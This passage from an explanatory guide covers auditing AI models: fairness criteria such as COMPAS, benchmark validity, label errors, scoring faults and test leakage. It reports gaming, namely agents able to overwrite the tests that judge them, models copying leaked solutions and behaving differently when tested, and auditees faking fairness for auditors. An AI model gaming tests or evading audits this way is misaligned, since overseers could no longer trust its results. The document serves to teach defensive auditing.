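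Both sides could therefore calculate correctly and still disagree about whether COMPAS was fair. An auditor can't settle the disagreement with more data, because someone first has to decide which errors matter most. A defendant who would not reoffend has good reason to care about false alarms, while a judge who must act on a score needs to know what it predicts. Fairness conditions cannot all hold at once, so Obermeyer and colleagues also had to choose. They asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill, because the score was meant to direct care to the sickest.

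COMPAS does not fully meet Northpointe's criterion either. According to ProPublica, 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, so a high score indicated a greater risk for men than for women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. The choice of threshold also affects the results. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as predictions of reoffending, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants high risk three times as often as White ones.

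A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its data. Correcting it lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the shares of predictions that are correct, but it has little effect on the rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. However, both sides' figures measure how many people the police arrested again, rather than how many committed another crime, and arrests also depend on where the police look.

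### What benchmarks for language models measure

Specifications for language models often name abstract properties such as reasoning, safety or bias. An auditor can't observe these directly and may use a benchmark as a proxy. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the property it is meant to capture. "Admitted within a day" has low construct validity as a measure of urgency, and the same may be true of many benchmarks.

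Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences. About a fifth of the papers did not define what they measured. Among the rest, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which has no agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. In choosing questions, 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on it in part.

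Questions chosen for convenience can distort a result in ways that are easy to overlook. The reviewers give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but less clearly valid for measuring logical reasoning in general. An auditor who uses GSM8K should therefore report the result as performance on school mathematics problems.

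The reviewers judged the papers but did not test the benchmarks. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement was about 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore best read as approximate.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested benchmarks by comparing their results. Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different properties should agree less. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

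Benchmarks for the same safety property often agreed only weakly, especially those for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content. By contrast, knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as much as reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, so an auditor who reported separate findings on knowledge and reasoning might be reporting the same thing twice.

The BBQ bias benchmark is the clearest example of a test that may measure the wrong property. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were more similar to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that developers often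 report no other measure of bias for recent commercial releases. If an auditor required only a minimum accuracy on BBQ, a developer could meet the requirement with a model that reasons better but is just as biased.

Benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different properties. In one analysis, sharing this grading method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than being meant to measure the same property did.

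Some benchmarks did separate the properties they were meant to. For example, models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model also refuses harmless ones. A specification therefore needs a limit on both harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused, just as the hospital needs a limit on both misses and flags.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because a property such as safety may have several parts that vary independently. The analysis also did not control for general ability, which can raise a model's scores on many benchmarks and may explain some of BBQ's resemblance to reasoning tests. The results give auditors good reason to examine a benchmark's questions before assuming that it measures the property it is named for.

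The hospital can apply the same method to its doctors' judgements. Patients the doctors call urgent should need emergency treatment, or get worse within hours, more often than other patients. The share of patients they call urgent should not depend on how many beds are free.

### Suitable criteria under ISAE 3000

Accountants have rules for judging criteria before they rely on them. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) requires the auditor to determine whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the work and again during planning. IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Suitable criteria must have five characteristics, which the hospital's auditor could apply to "admitted within a day" like this:

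| Characteristic | What it requires | "Admitted within a day" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps its intended users make their decision | Fails: the hospital needs to know who cannot wait |
| Completeness | The result omits nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the decision | Fails: it omits urgent patients who went home |
| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Passes: the admission time is in the record |
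| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Doubtful: staff may admit people who live alone more readily |
| Understandability | The intended users can understand the result | Passes only if the report gives the definition and not just the word "urgent" |

The definition does best on reliability, which helps explain why such criteria are tempting. A criterion such as "The model should be safe for patients" is weak on reliability, and the IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations. How much weight each characteristic deserves is a matter of professional judgement and depends on the purpose. For example, "Admitted within a day" would be a good criterion for a model that forecasts how many beds the hospital will need.

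Auditors may presume that criteria laid down in law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. The same goes for criteria that recognised expert bodies issue through a transparent process, as long as those criteria are relevant to the users' needs. This saves work, but it can also let a mistake that a whole industry shares go unchallenged. The Society of Actuaries, for example, evaluated ten widely used health algorithms, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how accurately they predicted cost. An auditor who adopted that measure could have cited a respected professional body in support.

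If the criteria are unsuitable, the auditor must first discuss the problem with the client. If the client won't change them, the auditor must decline the work unless the law requires it. An auditor who is legally required to do the work may not claim to have followed the standard. An auditor who discovers the problem after starting must consider withdrawing. If the auditor continues, they cannot give a clean conclusion and must instead give a qualified conclusion (one that states an exception), an adverse conclusion, or a disclaimer.

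### May the auditor change the criteria?

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can reject criteria but can't substitute better ones without the client's agreement. People who see an audit as a check against fixed criteria would mostly give the auditor no further power, out of fairness to the suppliers. If the criteria come from a law, an auditor who replaces them is making a decision that belongs to lawmakers. A known method may also make auditees more willing to accept the outcome. Raji and colleagues cite international surveys on tax audits, in which a fixed and vetted method was among the most effective ways to convince companies to respect the results and pay their taxes in full.

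On the statistical view, the auditor should reject a criterion that no sample could test, such as "performs well for typical patients". If the auditor and the client change a criterion after seeing the results, they need a new sample to test it. But the statistical view is little help when the specification names the wrong property, because the calculations are the same whether "urgent" refers to medical need or to free beds.

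An auditor has the most freedom when the audit is treated as an open investigation. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest that auditors check whether the developers' definition of quality is reasonable, as well as whether the system meets it, and they allow custom tests where the definition falls short. They mention COMPAS as a case in which meeting the specification may not have been enough. Developers can make their definition easier to challenge by writing a structured argument for why the system is good enough to use, with its assumptions and evidence. Raji and colleagues compare a model that passes every engineering test but conflicts with the company's ethical principles to a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings.

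This freedom means that two auditors of COMPAS could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. One might prefer equal rates of false alarms, while the other might prefer scores that mean the same for everyone. Readers might not realise that the auditors' values had determined their conclusions.

The auditor can avoid much of this conflict by reporting compliance and adequacy separately. Compliance means that the model meets the criterion as written. Adequacy means that the criterion is good enough for the client's decision. If the hospital had used "admitted within a day", its report could read:

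- Compliance: Version 3 missed 4% of the patients whom the hospital admitted within a day. It meets the 5% limit.
- Adequacy: The criterion does not measure urgency. Doctors reviewed 50 urgent patients who went home the same day, and Version 3 had missed 30 of them. The hospital should not use the compliance result to decide whether to switch the model on.

The supplier keeps the positive finding it earned, and the hospital can still compare its model with others that were given the same test. The report also makes clear that the hospital must rewrite its definition before it can fairly ask the supplier for a better model. For COMPAS, an auditor could report the result under each fairness criterion and leave the choice of criterion to the court or the legislature, which would have to defend that choice in public.

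If the auditor reports compliance and the adequacy of the criteria separately, a supplier may advertise only the compliance finding, so the overall conclusion must reflect both. The IAASB's ban on a clean conclusion under unsuitable criteria has this effect. The auditor may also need technical experts to judge whether the criteria are adequate. The hardest problem is that the auditor may hesitate to call the criteria inadequate, since the client often wrote them and pays the auditor. Raising the matter is easier before the work begins, when the client can still correct the criteria without discarding any results.

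If a law sets the criterion, neither the hospital nor the auditor can correct it. A separate statement on adequacy may then be the auditor's only way to warn readers that a model can comply with the law and still miss patients who need a doctor urgently.

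## When the inputs are faulty

An auditor with the right specification can still pass a bad model or fail a good one if any of the inputs is faulty. The inputs include the test cases, reference labels, scoring program, documents, access and model version.

### Wrong reference labels

Suppose the hospital's model has a true miss rate of 2.5%, half the limit. The doctors' labels are nearly right, but 3% of the patients they call urgent are not urgent. The model rightly leaves these patients unflagged, and the scoring program counts each of them as a miss. Among 1,000 patients with the label "urgent", the count looks like this:

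| | Patients | Counted as misses |
|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 970 | 24 |
| Not urgent, but labelled urgent | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 54 (5.4%) |

The model exceeds the 5% limit, but this is a false fail because more than half of its apparent misses are correct decisions. If the auditor tests 181 urgent cases and allows four misses, the wrong labels cut the model's chance of passing from about 53% to about 3%. A model that had learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes would flag the 30 patients and appear to miss only 2.4%.

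Label errors of this size are common. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels by comparing each label with the predictions of trained models. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged items. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

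On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of sketches. In the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. Some of the errors have no obvious correction. A majority of workers agreed on the algorithm's alternative for only 1,428 of the ImageNet images, and for another 597 they thought both labels fitted.

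Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the two image collections where Northcutt and colleagues tested this, which is reassuring for someone who only wants to pick the best model. But an auditor compares a model with a limit, and three percentage points matter a great deal when the limit is 5%.

Wrong labels can survive for years because developers build new benchmarks from old ones. Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models (*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 2026). Stronger models should be more likely than weaker ones to give a correct reference answer, so if they are less likely to give it, the reference answer is probably wrong. For each item, they fitted one curve under the assumption that an arbitrarily strong model would agree with the label and another under the assumption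 that it would not, and they flagged the item if the second fitted better.

Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Some of the mistakes came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and had passed unchanged into later benchmarks. But there were about 20 times as many unflagged items as flagged ones, so the method missed roughly 40% of the bad labels. The percentages also depend on GPT-5.4, which compared the judgements of several strong models to decide which labels were wrong. A misconception shared by those models could therefore make the percentages inaccurate. The method is a good way to choose which labels to recheck first, but it can't show that the others are correct.

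### Labels that hide misses

An urgent patient with the label "not urgent" has the opposite effect, because a miss disappears if the model overlooks the same patient.

This is especially likely when people label the cases with the model's help. Suppose the hospital shows its doctors the model's output to save time. The sample contains 200 urgent patients, and the model misses 16 of them, or 8%. The doctors accept the model's answer for nine of these 16 and label them "not urgent". The sample now seems to contain 191 urgent patients, of whom the model missed seven. The bad model therefore passes the audit with a measured miss rate of 3.7% instead of 8%.

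*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how strongly a language model's suggestions influence human annotators. In the experiment, 410 annotators assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, with five people reading each excerpt. Some worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by the model. The suggestions changed the labels significantly, and the model scored significantly better when the researchers judged it against the labels it had helped to create. The annotators who saw suggestions were not faster, but most groups reported more confidence in their answers.

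Experts are susceptible as well. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its suggestions. This doesn't prove that the labels got worse, since some suggestions may have corrected real mistakes. Both experiments involved labeling topics in text, on which reasonable people often differ, so doctors judging urgency may be harder to sway. But an auditor can't tell from the labels alone how many the model has changed, so the auditor shouldn't use them to test the same model.

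People who label images without seeing the model's output may still miss the same things it does. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews 44 studies of models that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the "correct" answer was a person's reading of the same image that the model received. The review also cites a study of human jaws in which people reading a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the lesions identified by tissue examination. A model that agreed with them perfectly would appear to miss nothing when it actually missed 73% of the lesions. The gap was smaller in a study of dogs, where readers of X-rays found 77%.

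The hospital's doctors could make the same mistake if they saw only the record as it stood 15 minutes after arrival. The model has to work from that record, but the doctors should also see the later test results and what happened to the patient.

An audit also undercounts misses if doctors check only the patients whom the model flagged. Reviewing 430 flagged patients instead of all 2,000 would save the hospital a lot of time, but every urgent patient the doctors found would be one the model had flagged, so the measured miss rate would be zero however bad the model was. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it makes a test seem better at finding disease than it is. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that leaving unverified patients out of the calculation has the same effect.

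The problem is common in studies of AI for breast cancer screening. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven had searched a cancer registry for women with a negative result. The other six reported only the cancers that screening had detected.

The hospital can avoid this bias and still save time by having its doctors review all 430 flagged patients and a random fifth of the 1,570 others. Each urgent patient they find in that random sample then counts as five misses. The estimate is less precise than a full review, but it doesn't systematically favour the model.

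### Broken scoring programs

A scoring program compares the model's output with the labels, and a small mistake in the program can change the result. Suppose the model crashes on 12 of 204 urgent patients and misses three others. The hospital's audit plan counts a crash as a miss, so the correct miss rate is 15 in 204, or 7.4%. If the program silently skips patients without an output, it reports three misses in 192, or 1.6%.

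Scoring is harder still for AI agents, because the program has to judge the result of many actions instead of comparing a yes or no with a label. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist has two main conditions. Under task validity, an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Under outcome validity, the scoring program should report success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks broke the condition on tasks, and seven broke the condition on outcomes. The researchers measured the effect of several faults:

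| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | On impossible requests, leaving the bookings unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks |
| SWE-Lancer, programming jobs | The agent can overwrite the tests that judge its work | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, programs for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory | The share of correct programs appears 31 percentage points too high |
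| OSWorld, tasks in a web browser | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, so the scoring program looks for parts that no longer exist | One agent's score is 28 percentage points too low |

The agent that did nothing on τ-bench outperformed one based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. The researchers picked well-known benchmarks, so seven in ten is not an estimate for all benchmarks, but it shows that even well-known ones can have faulty scoring. They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. Its scoring program counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the database had never run it. Fixing this and another fault removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

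In a much larger survey, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, unsuitable software environments and bad scoring. The agents reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and highest in safety and medicine, at about 42% each.

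People who checked 56 of the major faults fully confirmed 73% of them and confirmed 91% at least in part, so the true rate may be somewhat lower than 25.7%. But the agents also miss faults. In one benchmark, they found only 14 of the 21 problems that its maintainers had independently decided to fix. METR had similar trouble with its AI readers. A human should therefore confirm each fault before an auditor discards a task because of it.

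A check can also fail because it repeats the mistake it should catch. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines benchmarks in which models apply written policies. It traces some errors to both the process that created the reference answers and the replay meant to verify them. Running the same program twice would not reveal such an error, so someone has to work out some of the answers from the policy itself.

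### Leaked test cases

A test case leaks when the model gets access to it or its answer before or during the test. Suppose a model misses 8% of urgent patients whose records were not in its training data. If 40% of the urgent patients in the test were in that data and the model flags all of them correctly, its measured miss rate is 60% of 8%, or 4.8%, and it passes. Drawing the test patients at random does not prevent this if the supplier trained the model on records from the same winter as theirs.

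SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, suffered from both leaks and bad scoring. Each task describes a bug in an open-source program. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024, and leading AI companies used the benchmark to report their progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped doing so.

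OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers examining each task. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

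The leaks, by contrast, raised scores. The tasks come from public projects whose code often ends up in training data. For some tasks, every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from a later version of the program.

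Together, these two faults can lead the benchmark to rank a model that remembers more above one that programs better. A model that remembers the original correction can pass a flawed test, while one that solves the problem in its own way fails.

OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later in 2026 withdrew that recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's review of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

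By then, the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes are due to lenient tests, which let incomplete solutions through. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the problem the engineers named most often. Other passes may be due to leaked solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

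The share of tasks that are broken depends on what counts as broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, someone who audited the entire benchmark estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

Wrong labels can help an auditor find a leak. A model that has learned the subject should disagree with a wrong label, so agreement may mean that it has learned the test. Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but they can't tell which from its answers.

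### An auditee that answers the auditor differently

If the auditor sends test cases to the supplier's server, the supplier may recognise them and answer with a different model from the one ordinary users get. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for audits of demographic parity, which requires a model to give favourable answers to two groups at the same rate.

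Demographic parity is easy to fake because it doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. Suppose a bank's model approves loans for 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. When the auditor asks about these 200 people, the bank reports ten of the men's approvals as refusals and ten of the women's refusals as approvals. Both groups appear to have an approval rate of 50%, but the bank still uses the unaltered model for its real customers.

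An auditor who knows the right answers can try to detect the changes. In the paper's method, the auditor treats the model as honest only if its error on a set of labelled cases stays below a threshold. The paper proves that this method fails if the auditee knows which models the auditor would accept as honest, because the auditee can then give the answers of one that is also fair. The proof assumes that such a model exists, since otherwise the auditor could condemn the auditee without a test. An auditee that knows the auditor's data and threshold can work out which models would pass, so auditors can't rely on public data sets to detect cheating.

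If the labels are private, the auditee's best strategy is to change as few answers as possible. The paper derives the probability that the auditor will notice, assuming that every model compatible with the auditor's data is equally likely. This probability depends on the number of cases and the ratio δ/τ, where δ is the distance between the auditor's labels and the nearest perfectly fair set of answers, and τ is the amount of error the auditor tolerates. If δ is zero, the labels are already fair, so moving towards fairness doesn't take the auditee further from them and the auditor has no chance of noticing. If δ equals τ, the auditor is certain to notice.

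A stricter threshold makes cheating harder, but the auditor can't set it below the error rate of an honest model. Suppose the bank's real model is wrong about 30 of the 200 people, or 15%, and the auditor tolerates 20%. If all 20 changed answers were originally right, errors rise to 50, or 25%, and the auditor notices. But the bank could instead change the 20 answers its model was least sure of. If half of those were wrong, the changes correct ten errors and add ten new ones, so the error rate stays at 15% and the auditor doesn't detect the cheating.

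Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such audits with photographs of celebrities and census data on employment in Minnesota. The auditee could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups, which was almost always the whole difference. The researchers then varied the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000. With a model that recognises smiles, the auditee could not hide any of the difference once the sample was large enough. Smiles are easy to recognise, so an honest auditee's model makes few errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold. In the other three set-ups, the auditee could still hide some of the difference even from the largest samples.

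The simulations assume the worst case for the auditor, in which the auditee knows which questions belong to the audit and sees all of them before answering. They show what an auditee could do in that case but don't measure how often companies do it. The paper mentions two cases in which researchers found inconsistencies at Meta, one in data the company gave to scientists and the other in how a Facebook algorithm behaved before and during a study. It does not establish that either was deliberate.

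A miss rate is harder to fake than demographic parity because the hospital's supplier would need to know which patients are urgent. But the supplier could still fake it by answering the auditor with a slower, more expensive model or by having a doctor look at each record. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody at the supplier intends them to.

### A different version of the model

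An honest supplier can also provide the wrong version by accident. If the auditor tests an improved version that the hospital never receives, the result may be a false pass. If the auditor tests an old version with a fault that the supplier has since corrected, the result may be a false fail.

Models continue to change after the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) proposes "manipulation-proof" audits, in which the auditor chooses questions so that the fairness of any later model giving the same answers must lie within a small margin ε of the auditor's estimate. The auditor can then repeat the questions from time to time, and if the answers haven't changed, the result still holds. To choose the questions, however, the auditor must know what type of model the auditee uses.

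*Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing*, by Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, allows a small number of answers to differ, because even harmless retraining changes a few. In preliminary tests on the COMPAS data, this saved up to 400 questions for decision trees. For simpler linear models, choosing questions at random worked at least as well, and the original method was never much better than random choice.

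The hospital can manage without such methods if it keeps its labelled sample of patients secret. It can then run each new version on the same patients and calculate a new miss rate. The test stops being fair once the supplier learns which patients are in the sample.

### Documents, queries and inside access

How many of these faults an auditor can detect depends on the auditor's access. Akula and Garibay (2021) distinguish seven levels of access in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*. At the lowest, the auditor sees only how the developers work and relies on checklists. At the next three, the auditor can query the model, first with only made-up inputs, then with real ones, and then with the correct answers for comparison. At the fifth, the auditor can adjust and retrain the model. At the sixth, the auditor also knows what the model's training rewarded, and at the seventh, the auditor sees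 everything the developers see. The framework describes what auditors could do at each level but doesn't measure how many faults they find.

For the hospital, three kinds of access matter most:

| Question | Documents only | Queries only | Inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the miss rate? | The auditor has only the supplier's figure | The auditor can measure it with labelled cases | The auditor can measure it on the installed model |
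| Did test cases leak into training? | The list of training data may show it, if the list is complete | A model that recites a case proves a leak, but silence proves nothing | The auditor can search the training data |
| Which version gave the answers? | Release notes give the intended version | Changed answers reveal some changes | The auditor can compare the model's files |
| Do ordinary users get the same answers? | The auditor can't tell | The auditor can compare answers through an ordinary account | The auditor can read the code that directs requests |
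| Is every change in the log? | The auditor sees only obvious gaps | The auditor can't tell | The auditor can compare the log with the code repository |

Documents are the weakest of the three, partly because developers often don't record what an auditor needs. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) studied 85 public projects that showed some concern for matters such as privacy or fairness. Developers commonly logged how well their models performed, but not measures of fairness, privacy or explainability. Companies may keep better records than public projects do. When a record is missing, an auditor risks a false pass by assuming that nothing went wrong, or a false fail by assuming that something did.

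Wang and colleagues provide a rare measurement of what auditors gain from better access. Their AI agents audited several benchmarks twice, once from the task files alone and once with records of what happened when models attempted the tasks. On average, the audit of the files alone found only 53% of the major faults found with the records. Some faults, such as a changed software environment, were visible only in the records. The files were better for finding others, such as ambiguous descriptions, so an auditor who has the records should still read the files.

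Inside access to a model does not improve the reference labels. An auditor who can read all the supplier's code still needs doctors to decide which patients were urgent.

### Checks before execution

The auditor should check the inputs before anyone sees the model's results. Otherwise, the supplier of a model that failed may look for wrong labels only among the model's misses. These corrections can only lower the miss rate, because nobody looks for urgent patients whom both the doctors and the model overlooked.

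**Relabelling a sample.** A second group of doctors should relabel some of the records without seeing the first labels. The sample must include patients labelled "not urgent", where even rare errors matter. Suppose the first doctors label 200 patients urgent and 1,800 not urgent, and the model misses five of the 200, or 2.5%. If 1% of the 1,800 are in fact urgent and the model flagged none of them, it missed 23 of 218 urgent patients, or 10.6%. The second group would need to check about 300 of the "not urgent" records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one urgent patient. At three minutes a record, that takes each doctor 15 hours.

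**Known-answer cases.** The auditor should run the scoring program on made-up outputs whose correct scores are obvious. An output that flags nobody should have a miss rate of 100%, and one that flags everybody should have a miss rate of zero and break the limit on flags. If an output matches every label except ten planted misses, the program should count exactly ten misses. A few blank outputs will show how the program handles crashes. The first of these tests would have exposed the fault in τ-bench. For agents, Zhu and colleagues also recommend an automatic solver that completes each task correctly, which shows that the task is possible and that the scoring program accepts a right answer.

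**Version records.** The auditor can calculate a hash of the model's files, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters them. The hash should be the same when the supplier delivers the model, when the data scientist runs it and when the hospital switches it on. The auditor should also record the settings, such as the score above which the model flags a patient, because changing them can affect the miss rate even if the model stays the same.

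The hospital should choose test patients from its own records who arrived after the supplier finished training the model, and it should keep the labels to itself. The auditor can prevent most manipulation by running the model on a hospital server that has no connection to the supplier. If the model runs only on the supplier's server, the auditor should send the test records one at a time, mixed in with the hospital's ordinary requests. The auditor can also submit some records twice, once through the audit account and once through an ordinary one. If the answers differ more often than when the same account submits a record twice, the supplier has to explain why.

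## What to do after a negative finding

Partway through an audit, the auditor may discover that they have the wrong version of the model or that some other precondition doesn't hold. The model may also fail a criterion, an immediate danger may appear, or the evidence may be inconclusive. Strictly, only a failed criterion is a negative finding, but in all four cases the auditor has to decide whether to stop, continue or start again. Stopping saves money and can prevent harm, while continuing can uncover more faults and explain the ones already found.

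### When a precondition fails

Suppose the hospital's data scientist discovers in week 3 that the files on the server are not Version 3. Any miss rate measured with them would be another model's, so nobody should run the tests until the supplier delivers the right files. The doctors can keep judging records, because their labels describe the patients and will be just as useful for the right version. The lead auditor can also keep comparing the change log with the code repository.

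If the doctors had been looking at the model's output while they worked, the labelling would have to stop instead. Faulty inputs and unsuitable criteria rarely spoil every part of an audit, so the auditor should first work out which tasks the fault affects. For those tasks, the finding is "not determined" rather than a failure.

The 2018 edition of ISO's guidelines mentions ending an audit early only where the evidence indicates that the "audit objectives are unattainable". The team leader should then report the reasons to the client and the auditee. They can change the plan, the objectives or the scope, or they can terminate the audit. ISO (2025) kept this wording in a draft of the current edition and added the people who manage the audit programme to those the team leader should inform. If the auditee can't supply missing documents in time, the guidelines recommend only deciding whether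 to continue the audit or suspend it until the problem is solved.

ISO also suggests that the auditor explain at the opening meeting what could end the audit early. A supplier that first hears of a stopping rule after a bad result may suspect the auditor made it up.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Auditor Handbook* (2020) lists six reasons a team leader may call off an audit after the opening meeting: incomplete implementation of the auditee's system, lack of cooperation from the auditee, a sudden strike, a lockout on the day of the audit, a national calamity, or an industrial disaster. A large number of negative findings is not on the list. The closest reason is incomplete implementation, which concerns a system that isn't ready for an audit. Even when another audit is inevitable, the team must make every effort to carry out the current one and tell the auditee which nonconformities it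 has observed. The team leader must also report any objectives the team did not achieve and any areas it did not cover.

These rules are for management systems, where an auditor already at a factory can check one more department at little extra cost. Testing a model can be much more expensive. But the duty to report what the team has already found applies just as well to a model audit, and it adds almost no cost.

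### When the model fails a criterion

How much evidence it takes to establish a failure depends on how the criterion is worded. One counterexample is enough if the criterion contains "never" or "every". The hospital requires the supplier to log every change, so a single unlogged release establishes a failure, however many others the auditor checks. If the criterion is a miss rate of "at most 5%", one miss is not enough, because a model that meets the limit can still miss a patient in a small sample. A model with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of missing at least one of the first ten urgent patients, which would make its measured rate 10% or more.

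When an audit tests a rate against a limit, the result can still be settled before the sample is complete. The plan with 181 urgent cases allows four misses, so the model fails at the fifth. A model that misses 8% of urgent patients reaches its fifth miss after about 62 urgent cases on average. If the data scientist compares the labels with the model's output as the labels come in, the hospital can stop there and save each doctor about 60 hours. Stopping early does not change the risk of a false pass or a false fail, because the remaining cases could not have changed the result.

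Stopping an audit at the fifth miss makes the measured miss rate too high on average, because the last case counted is always a miss. If the fifth miss comes at the 40th urgent case, the measured rate is five in 40, or 12.5%. Leaving out the last case corrects the bias and gives four in 39, or 10.3%.

The case for continuing is that a failed test gives little information about why the model failed. With a true miss rate of 8%, the full sample would contain about 14 misses instead of five, and a pattern such as the trouble with interpreters is easier to see in 14 records. Stopping can also hide other faults. If the auditor stops at the first failed criterion each time, the supplier may fix the misses, then fail on the number of flags, fix that, and then fail on the log, so it would take three audits to find faults that one could have found.

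Whether to continue an audit after a negative finding should usually depend on what the client plans to do next. If a hospital is choosing between five suppliers, it can drop the one that failed and spend its doctors' time on the others. If the hospital is tied to one supplier, or if a supplier is auditing its own model before launch, someone will have to repair the model and will need to know everything wrong with it.

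The auditor can also stop only the doctors' labeling, which is the expensive part, once the fifth miss has settled the result. The auditor then reads the five records, counts the flags and finishes checking the log. These steps require few more labels. This is the best choice for most audits because it gives the supplier much of what it needs for a repair at a small part of the cost.

### When an immediate danger appears

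Suppose the hospital is trying out Version 3 on the night shift during the audit. The auditor notices that the model gives no output when a record lacks a date of birth. Many patients who arrive unconscious and alone have no date of birth on record, and the night staff have started to treat "no flag" as "not urgent".

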